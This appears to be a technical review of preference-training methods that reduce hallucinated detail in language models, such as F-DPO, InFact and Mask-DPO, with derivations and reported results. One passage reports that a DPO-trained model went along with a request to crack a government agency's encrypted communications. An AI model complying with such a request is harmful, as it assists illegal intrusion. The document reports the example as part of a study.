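With the penalty, the year is the best answer, even though the day is more likely right than wrong. The day would be best only if its chance of being right rose above about 0.73. Without the penalty, the day is best by a wide margin. The year becomes better than the day once the penalty exceeds about 0.25, so the choice between them here depends heavily on a number that Ellinger and Groh simply fixed.

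GRANOLA's decay rate, $\lambda$, similarly affects which answer scores highest. If the four answers count as levels 1 to 4, the day has the highest expected informativeness when $\lambda$ is above about 0.23, the year when it is between about 0.03 and 0.23, and the decade when it is below about 0.03.

The penalty for errors can also determine whether training appears to improve real models. Ellinger and Groh scored their models' answers about dates and places with errors at −1 and again with errors at 0, multiplying the scores by 100. With errors at −1, their training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on dates from 20.0 to 37.5. With errors at 0, the same answers scored 59.0 before training and 57.0 after it. On places, the scores of all four models fell with errors at 0, while three of the four rose with errors at −1. The training made those models wrong less often, which raises the score more when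 errors are penalized.

Measuring uncertainty avoids an arbitrary count of levels but requires an arbitrary starting window. A millennium is sensible for a list of famous people from all periods, but it is far too wide for a living film star, since every reader already knows that the star was born in the last hundred years or so. Narrowing the window from 1,000 years to 100 reduces the credit for the correct century from 0.18 to zero, and for the correct year from 0.54 to 0.44.

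For places, Ellinger and Groh start from the 1,092 cities in their data and estimate how many remain once the answer gives the continent, country or region. Naming the continent earns a credit of 0.18, the country 0.51, the region 0.80 and the city 1. The credits are based on a typical number of cities at each level, so naming a tiny country earns as much as naming a huge one. They acknowledge that a uniform starting point and a fixed penalty ignore how the value of information varies with context.

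A scheme could also give partial credit for a wrong date that has the right year or month. Suppose "10 March 1879" earned the 0.73 for March 1879, minus a penalty $k$ for the false day. If the model is sure of the month, guessing the day raises its expected score when the guess has more than a $k/(k+0.27)$ chance of being right. This threshold is about 79% for $k = 1$ but only 27% for $k = 0.1$. Partial credit separates small errors from large ones, but if the penalty for the false part is too low, it encourages the guessing that the scheme was meant to stop.

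### A derivation of what weighted pairs teach

Because a preference pair records only which answer won, the strength of the penalty has to enter DPO in some other way. One option is to give more weight to pairs in which false detail loses. The effect of that weight follows from the DPO loss if we make some simplifying assumptions:

- Each pair sets a fine answer against a coarse one, and the coarse one is always true.
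- The labeller always knows whether the fine answer is true. If it is, the fine answer is the chosen one. If it is false, the coarse answer is.
- Across a group of prompts that look alike to the model, the fine answer is true with chance $p$.
- Training can set the reward gap for that group freely and continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

Let $d$ be the implicit reward of the fine answer minus that of the coarse one. Pairs in which the fine answer wins have weight 1, and pairs in which it loses have weight $c$. The average loss for the group is

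$$L(d) = -p\,\log\sigma(d) \;-\; c\,(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p\,(1-\sigma(d)) = c\,(1-p)\,\sigma(d)$, and solving for the gap gives

$$d^{*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log c = \operatorname{logit}(p) - \log c.$$

The gap is positive, and training favours detail, only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 0.5 with equal weights ($c = 1$), 0.75 with $c = 3$, and 0.9 with $c = 9$. A test that takes off three points for a wrong answer has the same threshold as $c = 3$.

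"Favours" here means relative to the reference model. Training at the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of the fine answer over the coarse one by $e^{d^{*}/\beta}$. If $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about 58-fold with $c = 1$ and fall by a factor of 1,024 with $c = 3$. A modest change in the weight can therefore turn a model that nearly always gives the day into one that nearly never does. In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum, so the real change should be smaller.

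The formula also gives the weight that would reproduce a given scoring rule. Under Ellinger and Groh's credits, giving only the year loses 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 if the day would have been right, and giving the day loses 0.54 + 1 = 1.54 if it is wrong. The matching weight is the ratio of the second loss to the first, about 3.3, which puts the threshold at 0.77. For a month against a year, the ratio is about 7.9 and the threshold about 0.89, because the month adds less information than the day while an error loses just as much credit. A single weight therefore can't match the utility at every level of detail.

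The assumption about labellers is probably the least realistic. If the labeller misses half of the false details and marks the detailed answers containing them as chosen, the threshold for $c = 3$ drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Heavier weights can compensate only if someone knows roughly how many errors the labeller misses.

The formula also describes groups of prompts, not single ones. For one prompt the fine answer is either true or false, so a model that memorises its training pairs will keep widening the gap in the direction the label favours. How it generalises to new prompts then depends on which signals of its own uncertainty it learns to use. If it has a good signal, it can learn a different gap for each level of confidence, and $c$ sets the cut-off.

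If vaguer answers can also be false, both answers in a pair can be wrong. The usual order doesn't rank two false answers, so training on it doesn't teach the model to prefer the one closer to the truth. Repeating a pair $c$ times has the same effect as giving it a weight of $c$, so if a dataset has more pairs of one kind than another, that kind gets more total weight even if nobody intended it.

### Training on correctness and detail together in InFact

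Cohen and colleagues combine correctness and informativeness in one reward. A correct answer at level $j$ of the list, where level 1 is the finest, earns $1/\sqrt{j}$. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer −1. On the illustrative chances above, with day, month, year and decade as levels 1 to 4, the expected rewards are 0.20, 0.19, 0.50 and 0.47. The year again has the highest expected reward, but the decade is close because $1/\sqrt{j}$ falls less with each coarser level.

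The training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question and then learns from a corrected target. If its answer was right but coarse, the target is a randomly chosen answer from the next finer level. If its answer was right and already at the finest level, the question is skipped. If its answer was wrong, the target is "I don't know". The second stage trains the model on the reward, either by reinforcement learning or by using the reward as a preference score for DPO. The two methods gave similar results on the smallest model, so Cohen and colleagues used only DPO for the larger ones.

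The 3,000 training questions come in equal parts from GRANOLA's data and from two sets of questions with several correct answers. For those two sets, a "finer" answer is a longer list. For example, when asked where a publisher's newspapers appear, the model goes from naming one city to naming pairs of cities and finally all five. Two-thirds of the training questions therefore reward completeness rather than granularity.

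On GRANOLA's test questions, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2. Abstentions score zero for informativeness, so the model can't have raised that score by abstaining more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most specific answers reached 71.5% accuracy and 58.0 informativeness. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came from the training data rather than the reward, as did a smaller share of the informativeness gain.

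Cohen and colleagues also tested the models on general factual questions, and conclude that they improved accuracy and informativeness without a trade-off. The precision and recall that they report make it possible to work out what happened to every 100 questions:

| Test, Llama-3.1-8B | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
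| PopQA | 38.5 | 61.5 | 35.9 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9 | 71.1 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 65.2 |

The model made far fewer errors, but it also gave fewer right answers on all three tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the number of right answers fell by about a quarter. Many readers would accept that trade-off, but the tests don't measure how detailed the remaining answers were.

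With eight worked examples in the prompt and no training, the same model came surprisingly close to the full method. Per 100 questions, it gave 46.1 right answers and 24.5 wrong ones on TriviaQA, and 21.4 right and 17.0 wrong on Natural Questions. The full method did better on both tests, but its lead over this simpler method was much smaller than its lead over the untouched model.

Both stages contributed. On TriviaQA, 70.1% of the fully trained model's attempted answers were right. This fell to 59.5% without the first stage and 57.1% without the second. Cohen and colleagues attribute the first drop to the original models rarely abstaining. A model has to abstain sometimes before a reward can make it abstain more often.

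However, the first stage is risky when a model says "United States" because it doesn't know the city, since the training target names the city anyway. Lin and colleagues found that training a model on facts new to it can teach it to write in a detailed style without learning the facts. Ellinger and Groh avoid this by using only details that a model already produces or recognises. The InFact results don't show this problem, perhaps because the same training also replaced wrong answers with abstentions.

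Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors made by their trained model and found signs of another side effect. In 84% of cases the original model had also been wrong, and another 3% were abstentions that their checker had missed. In the remaining 13% the new answers were much longer than the originals, and they suspect that the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information. This is plausible because longer lists earned more reward on most of the training questions.

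### A strict order of criteria for legal answers

Some designers compare answers on one criterion at a time to avoid deciding how much correct detail makes up for an error. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs this way for legal questions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. The model receives retrieved passages with each question and should answer only from those passages.

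Four models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each model answered every question six times, with a different set of passages each time, which produced 2,400 responses. For each question, three sets included the passage that answers it, mixed with distracting ones, and three left it out.

If the passages don't contain the answer, an abstention beats any attempt, and nothing else counts. If they do, four criteria apply in a fixed order:

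1. whether the response attempts an answer
2. whether the passages support it
3. whether it reaches the correct legal conclusion
4. whether it is complete, meaning that it gives the rule, condition or exception needed to justify the conclusion

The first criterion on which two responses differ decides which one ranks higher, and tied pairs are discarded. In one example, the question is whether jurors who saw publicity about a case before the trial must be excused. "No" is correct, but it ranks below a response that also says judges can usually deal with prejudice by directing the jury. Detail counts only when two responses are equal on every other criterion, so no amount of it can make up for a missing source or a wrong conclusion.

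The first criterion reverses part of the usual order. When the passages contain the answer, it ranks any attempt above an abstention, even if the attempt is unsupported or wrong. With randomly chosen distractors, the models attempted an answer 78.5% of the time, but only 64.0% of all responses were supported, correct and complete. Almost a fifth of the attempts therefore had some fault but would still have ranked above an abstention.

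There is an argument for this, because a model that has the right passage and declines to answer has failed at its task. For a client relying on the answer, though, a false statement of the law seems worse than no statement. A designer could fix this and keep most of the scheme by ranking only supported and correct attempts above abstentions. Franzone and colleagues describe their rule as one possible version and say that others may strike a different balance.

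A strict order also affects how much training each criterion receives. Of the 1,220 pairs left after removing ties, 957 were decided by whether to answer at all, 169 by support, 56 by correctness and only 38, about 3%, by completeness. Completeness decided so few because it came last in the order, and few pairs of responses were equal on the first three criteria but different on the fourth.

After training on these pairs alone, one model, Ministral-8B, picked the preferred response only 61.9% of the time, up from 59.3%. It reached 81.8% after the researchers rewrote responses so that length no longer revealed which one was preferred. These figures measure how well the model ranks existing responses, and Franzone and colleagues did not test whether it also writes better ones. The figures also provide little evidence about detail, because the original validation and test sets together contained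 just seven pairs in which completeness determined which response was preferred.

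## Changing the loss: corrected labels, margins and weights

A ranking of true detail, vaguer answers and false detail affects a model only through the loss. The standard DPO loss treats every label as correct and all rejected answers alike. Researchers have tried swapping wrongly ordered pairs, requiring a wider gap between the answers in some pairs, and giving pairs different weights. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines swapping with a wider gap in a method called F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO).

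### Factuality labels and flipped pairs

F-DPO starts from ordinary preference pairs and adds a label *h* to each response, 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. If the chosen response has a 1 and the rejected one a 0, the method swaps them. For example, a rater comparing answers to a question about Australia's capital might prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra", and the swap makes "Canberra" the chosen response. If both responses have the same label, the method keeps the rater's preference, even when both are hallucinated.

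GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses, with instructions to mark a response as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, as well as if it was factually wrong. This affects how F-DPO treats detail, because a strict judge might call "1879" a vague answer to when Einstein was born, even though it is true.

| Pair | If the judge accepts "1879" | If the judge calls "1879" vague |
|---|---|---|
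| "14 March 1879" and "1879" | The rater's preference stands | The exact date wins |
| "10 March 1879" and "1879" | The year wins | The rater's preference stands |

A judge that penalises vagueness therefore protects true detail, but it leaves a false date uncorrected if the rater liked it. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o-mini rejected answers that were true but vague. The rule about unverifiable statements may also penalise true details about obscure subjects.

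### What the margin does

F-DPO also adds a margin, the amount by which the chosen response must beat the rejected one before the loss becomes small. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

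Here $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, $\lambda$ is the size of the margin, and $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ is the rejected response's label minus the chosen one's. After swapping, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen response is factual and 0 otherwise. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the standard DPO loss.

The margin keeps a pair contributing to training for longer. Each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda\Delta h - m))$, which shrinks as the gap grows. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$. The paper doesn't state its $\beta$, so the table below assumes the common value of 0.1.

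| Gap $m$ | Gradient weight, no margin | With $\lambda = 20$ | With $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

At the start of training, the margin only doubles the pair's weight. At a gap of 50, the pair has almost no weight under standard DPO but nearly full weight under F-DPO.

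A gap of 50 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{50}$. Spread over a 200-word answer, that is a modest factor of about 1.28 per word. But if two answers differ only in the day of the month, a gap of 50 is far more than is needed to stop the model from writing the wrong day. For such pairs, a margin of 100 in effect applies a constant push until training ends.

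A margin also affects the choice between exact and vague answers differently from a weight. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation for weighted pairs, let $p$ be the chance that the fine answer is true, $d$ its implicit reward minus that of the coarse answer, and $M = \beta\lambda$. The average loss is

$$L(d) = -p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d-M),$$

and it is lowest when $p\,\sigma(-d) = (1-p)\,\sigma(d+M)$. Setting $d = 0$ gives the chance of being right above which training favours detail:

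$$p = \frac{\sigma(M)}{\sigma(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

This threshold is one-half without a margin and approaches two-thirds as the margin grows. Giving a weight of 2 to pairs in which false detail loses also puts the threshold at two-thirds, but produces very different rewards.

| Chance the fine answer is true | Best $d$, standard DPO | Weight of 2 | Margin $M = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.08 |
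| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | −1.10 | −9.31 |

The margin barely reduces the reward for detail that is nearly always right, and it strongly discourages detail that is wrong more often than right. This is close to what a designer would want. However, the margin can't raise the confidence threshold above about 67%, which may be too low for a medical dose. A stricter threshold also requires a weight. The result also depends on the model being able to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

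### F-DPO on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. To get more false answers, they had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers. They then balanced the data, which left 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of these, the preferred response was factual and the other was hallucinated, so the margin applied. Both responses were factual in 15,000 pairs and hallucinated in the other 10,000.

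They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. Answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Hallucination rate before training | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
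| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. The claim of consistent improvement across all models is therefore true only in comparison with standard DPO.

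Some of the differences are small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that each model was tested on 500 answers. If so, Gemma-2-2B's rise over its untrained version is nine answers and Gemma-2-9B's improvement is two, and either could be chance. Qwen3-8B's improvement is about 170 answers. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds, and F-DPO still did better than standard DPO, with an average rate of 29.2% compared with 41.3%.

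They tested swapping and the margin separately on five models. For Qwen2.5-14B, standard DPO had a hallucination rate of 8.0%. Swapping alone reduced it to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%. The margin reduced the rate more than swapping did for three of the other models, but for Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone gave the lowest rate. The published margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three measures, so one row may be a copying error.

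The margin-only version may also have corrected labels indirectly, by removing wrongly ordered pairs from training almost completely. If the false response is the chosen one and nobody swaps the pair, $\Delta h$ is −1 and the formula adds 100 to the gap instead of subtracting it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's initial gradient weight then drops from 0.5 to about 0.00005, assuming the code followed the formula.

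The value of pairs in which both answers are false is less clear. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that keeping them helps, because Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate was 0.8% with them and 2.4% without them. But without these pairs, two of the five models had lower hallucination rates and four had higher average factuality scores. Since both answers in such a pair have the same factuality label, the model learns from whatever else made the rater prefer one of them.

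Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 1.2% when trained on half the data, the same as with the full data in that experiment, and 5.0% when trained on a quarter. The researchers also tried margins from 0 to 100 and recommend 100, although a margin of 20 already did much better than standard DPO. They warn that very large margins may suppress other qualities, such as helpfulness and style.

### What the scores can show about detail

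GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and scored the trained models, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers. This is reassuring, but people can also miss a plausible false date.

The factuality scores also depended on more than accuracy. In one example, a user asked for help cracking a government agency's encrypted communications. The DPO-trained model went along with the request, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests.

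Small false details probably had little effect on the reported hallucination rates, because the scoring guide gives 8 or 9 to a mostly correct answer with minor inaccuracies. A biography with one wrong day would probably not count as hallucinated. But under the strict prompt used for the training labels, that same error could mark the whole biography as false, and the label wouldn't show which detail was wrong. The loss would then lower the probability of the correct details along with the wrong one, unless the penalty applied only to the false words.

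F-DPO did less well on other prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, it lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for three. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the researchers' own test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most of the models had rates below 3% before F-DPO training, which left little room to improve.

The results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, don't rely on GPT-4o-mini as judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct answer from a list 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. When it wrote its own answers after F-DPO, they overlapped slightly less with the reference answers than before training. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise responses, which is plausible but leaves open how much true detail the model dropped.

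The helpfulness results in the appendices are only indirect evidence of whether the models kept correct detail. On the researchers' own test, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven F-DPO models more helpful than both the untrained and the standard DPO versions. Llama-3-8B scored 5.57 before training, 6.36 with standard DPO and 7.50 with F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness hardly changed in five models, rose from 7.30 to 7.60 in Llama-3.2-1B and fell from 8.21 to 8.00 in Qwen3-8B. The judge had instructions to consider whether answers were complete, so a general collapse into empty answers is unlikely. But the scores can't show whether the models kept the exact dates they knew, because nobody counted specific claims.

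### Weighting errors by severity

F-DPO gives every hallucinated response the same label, whether a date is off by a day or a century. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues propose HD-DPO (hallucination-differentiated DPO), which is meant to distinguish mild from severe errors by models that describe images.

GPT-4V, a model that can read images, finds the false sentences in a description and corrects them. The corrected description becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Each false sentence then scores 0.5 if the model being trained recognises the error unaided, 1 if it needs GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it doesn't recognise the error even with the explanation. The score is higher if the sentence contains several types of error or gets an object wrong. The response's severity score $s$ is the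 average of these scores, weighted by length.

The score enters the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HD-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - s\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Because $s$ multiplies only the rejected response's term, it gives severe errors extra weight but also lets training reduce the loss on them by making both responses less likely. Suppose $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and training lowers both log-ratios to −10. The model favours the chosen response no more than before, and the standard DPO loss stays at 0.69, but the HD-DPO loss falls to 0.47. For $s = 0.5$, the same change raises the HD-DPO loss to 0.97.

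The formula also loses part of DPO's justification. Because the two responses have different multipliers, the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, leaving the term $(1-s)\,\beta\log Z(x)$. Multiplying the whole loss for a pair by $s$ would avoid both problems.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless found some benefit from adding severity to the loss. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older image-and-text model, on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Its hallucination rate was 58% before training and 49% after standard DPO on images selected as hard to describe. Adding severity to the loss reduced the rate to 44%, or about five fewer hallucinated answers, and directing the model's attention to the relevant parts of the image reduced it to 41%.

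This approach would need a different score for dates or doses. The self-check measures how hard an error is for the model to recognise, but a date that is off by a century could be easy to recognise as wrong and still badly mislead a reader.

### Weighting labels by reliability

F-DPO needs a fact-checker to find wrongly ordered pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead estimate which labels to trust from the preference data itself. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

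$$P(\text{label}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\tanh(d/2),$$

where $d$ is now the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With $w = 1$, this is the probability used in standard DPO. With $w = 0.5$, the probability is one-half whatever the model does, so the pair teaches nothing. With $w = 0$, the pair counts as if someone had swapped its labels.

The method first trains a model with standard DPO. It then lowers the weights of pairs whose labels strongly contradict that model's preferences, trains again and repeats. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so if the model's preferences keep contradicting a label strongly enough, the pair's weight can reach 0, which reverses the pair.

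Luo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the labels in a fine-tuning dataset and report that RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as they flipped more. It was also higher than that of standard DPO trained on clean labels. A win rate measures preference, so these results don't show that the model wrote fewer false details.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose flipped and correct labels are equally likely and the true reward gap $d$ is known. With one label per pair, even the best test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 43% for a gap of 0.3 and 12% for a gap of 2. Collecting more pairs doesn't help with a particular close comparison, but asking a second rater about it might.

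For false detail, systematic bias is a greater concern than random label flips. In the earlier example of a rater who missed most false dates, the exact date won 88% of comparisons. The rater caught an error in the other 12%, but a model trained on these labels would classify those correct labels as mistakes, and RW-DPO might reduce their weight or reverse them. It would avoid this only if the model could distinguish false dates from true ones.

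RW-DPO relies on most labels being correct, so it is suited to correcting careless clicks and accidental reversals, but not a bias that most raters share. F-DPO can correct a shared bias if its fact-checker is reliable, because its factuality labels don't come from the raters.

### How a correct chosen response can become less likely

Even when the labels are right, DPO can make the chosen response less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several earlier accounts of this effect, including work by Pal and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues in 2024. The paper also shows that similar failures can occur even with unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

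Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. They leave the responses abstract, but the correct exact date, the year and a false exact date would fit. The model has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses these probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{true date}) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(\text{year}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(\text{false date}) = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

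Here $Z = 1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\theta = 0$, each response has probability one-third.

If nearly all the training pairs compare the year with the false date, DPO increases $\theta$ because the year is usually preferred. This also makes the true date less likely. At $\theta = 0.5$, the year has a probability of 51%, the false date 31% and the true date 19%. The average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88, even though the training preferences were accurate.

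Real models have billions of parameters, but they also use the same parameters for many answers. A short calculation shows why this matters most when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. One small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

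$$\|g_w\|^2 - \|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the responses have little in common, $\cos\varphi$ may be near 0, and the chosen response becomes more likely. If they are nearly identical, $\cos\varphi$ is usually close to 1, and the chosen response becomes less likely whenever the rejected one has a slightly larger gradient.

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.2 and $\cos\varphi = 0.95$. Up to a common scale, the chosen response's log-probability then falls by 0.14 and the rejected one's by 0.30. The gap widens by only 0.16, slightly more than the drop in the chosen response's log-probability. With $\cos\varphi = 0.3$, the chosen response's log-probability would instead rise by 0.64.

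"Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" and "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879" are this kind of pair. The words before the day are the same in both, so their probabilities cancel exactly and the loss doesn't keep them likely. The month and year come after the day, so training raises their probability after "14" and lowers it after "10". Because the two contexts are similar, the second change can undo the first. Pal and colleagues reported that probabilities fell especially in datasets where the paired responses differed by only a few edits.

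F-DPO's machine-corrupted answers, made by adding two or three errors to a correct text, may carry the same risk. A large margin could increase that risk by continuing to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards after standard DPO would have almost stopped. Chaduvula and colleagues report this gap but not the chosen response's probability, so their results don't show whether this happened.

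### Anchoring the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[m - \kappa\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows as the response becomes less likely than that.

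Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, use a separate anchoring term in SymMPO, their training method for image-and-text models. For one chosen response, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \delta\right),$$

where $x$ includes the image. They set $\delta$ to 0 and add this term to the rest of the loss with a weight of 1. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, it still rewards increases after the chosen response has become more likely than under the reference model.

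The table below compares three outcomes that standard DPO can't tell apart, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Standard DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO plus anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| −5 | −8 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.53 |

Both remedies penalise the last outcome, but only the separate anchor distinguishes the first two.

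SymMPO is a useful test because its training pairs are deliberately similar. It takes two images that look alike and uses the correct answer for each as the rejected answer for the other. Removing the anchor when training LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 59.4%, slightly above the 56.2% measured before SymMPO training. Accuracy on AMBER, another hallucination test, fell from 82.6% to 79.5%, but the score on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose from 34.8 to 36.2.

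Liu and colleagues say the anchor helps because it keeps correct responses likely, which fits the calculation above. They report test scores for their ablation but not the probabilities, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. Removing the part of the loss that keeps the reward gaps similar for the two images also raised the MMHal-Bench rate, to 54.2%.

An anchor helps only if the model has learned the facts in the chosen response. Otherwise, it could reinforce the kind of invented detail that Lin and colleagues found.

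The anchor also doesn't protect correct answers outside the pair. If the pair prefers "14 March 1879" to "10 March 1879", the anchor helps keep the correct date likely. But if the preferred answer is only "1879", the anchor helps keep that answer likely, and training against "10 March 1879" can also lower the probability of "14 March 1879" because the two dates are so similar.

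## Confining the penalty to the words that are false

Suppose a fact-checker compares two ten-sentence biographies of Einstein. One has nine true sentences and one false one, and the other has four true and six false, so the first becomes the chosen response. Standard DPO then raises the probability of all ten sentences in the chosen biography, including the false one, and lowers the probability of all ten in the other, including the four true ones. The ranking is correct, but the training signal is wrong for five of the twenty sentences. An anchoring term doesn't fix this, because it protects the chosen biography's false sentence along with the true ones.

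It is normal for an answer to mix true and false sentences. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 177 factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B, and their checker marked about half the sentences in its answers as false. Their training method, also called Mask-DPO, leaves out false sentences in preferred answers and true sentences in rejected ones.

### How Mask-DPO works

The method builds and uses each pair in four steps:

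1. The model being trained writes 32 different answers to a question.
2. A separate checking model, ANAH-v2, compares each sentence with a reference document. It labels the sentence "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" or "unverifiable". The first two labels count as correct and the last two as false.
3. Each answer's score is its share of correct sentences. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.
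4. Training ignores the false sentences in the chosen response and the correct sentences in the rejected one.

The last step is possible because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences. For sentence $s_i$, which follows the sentences $s_{<i}$, the log-ratio is

$$\rho_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}.$$

Let $a_i$ be 0 if the checker accepts the sentence and 1 if it rejects it. The masked loss is then

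$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\big), \qquad M_w = \sum_{i \in y_w,\; a_i = 0}\rho_i, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j \in y_l,\; a_j = 1}\rho_j.$$

The table below shows a made-up pair partway through training.

| Response | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | Counts in Mask-DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Einstein was born in Ulm. | Yes | +2 | Yes |
| Chosen | He married Mileva Marić in 1901. | No, in 1903 | +3 | No |
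| Rejected | Einstein was born in 1879. | Yes | −4 | No |
| Rejected | He died in 1965. | No, in 1955 | −1 | Yes |

Standard DPO counts all four changes, so the gap is (2 + 3) − (−4 − 1) = 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.31. But 7 of those 10 points come from unwanted changes, since the false wedding date became more likely and the true birth year less likely. Mask-DPO counts only the changes to the birthplace and the date of death, which give a gap of 2 − (−1) = 3. Its loss is therefore higher, at 0.55, and training continues to adjust those two claims.

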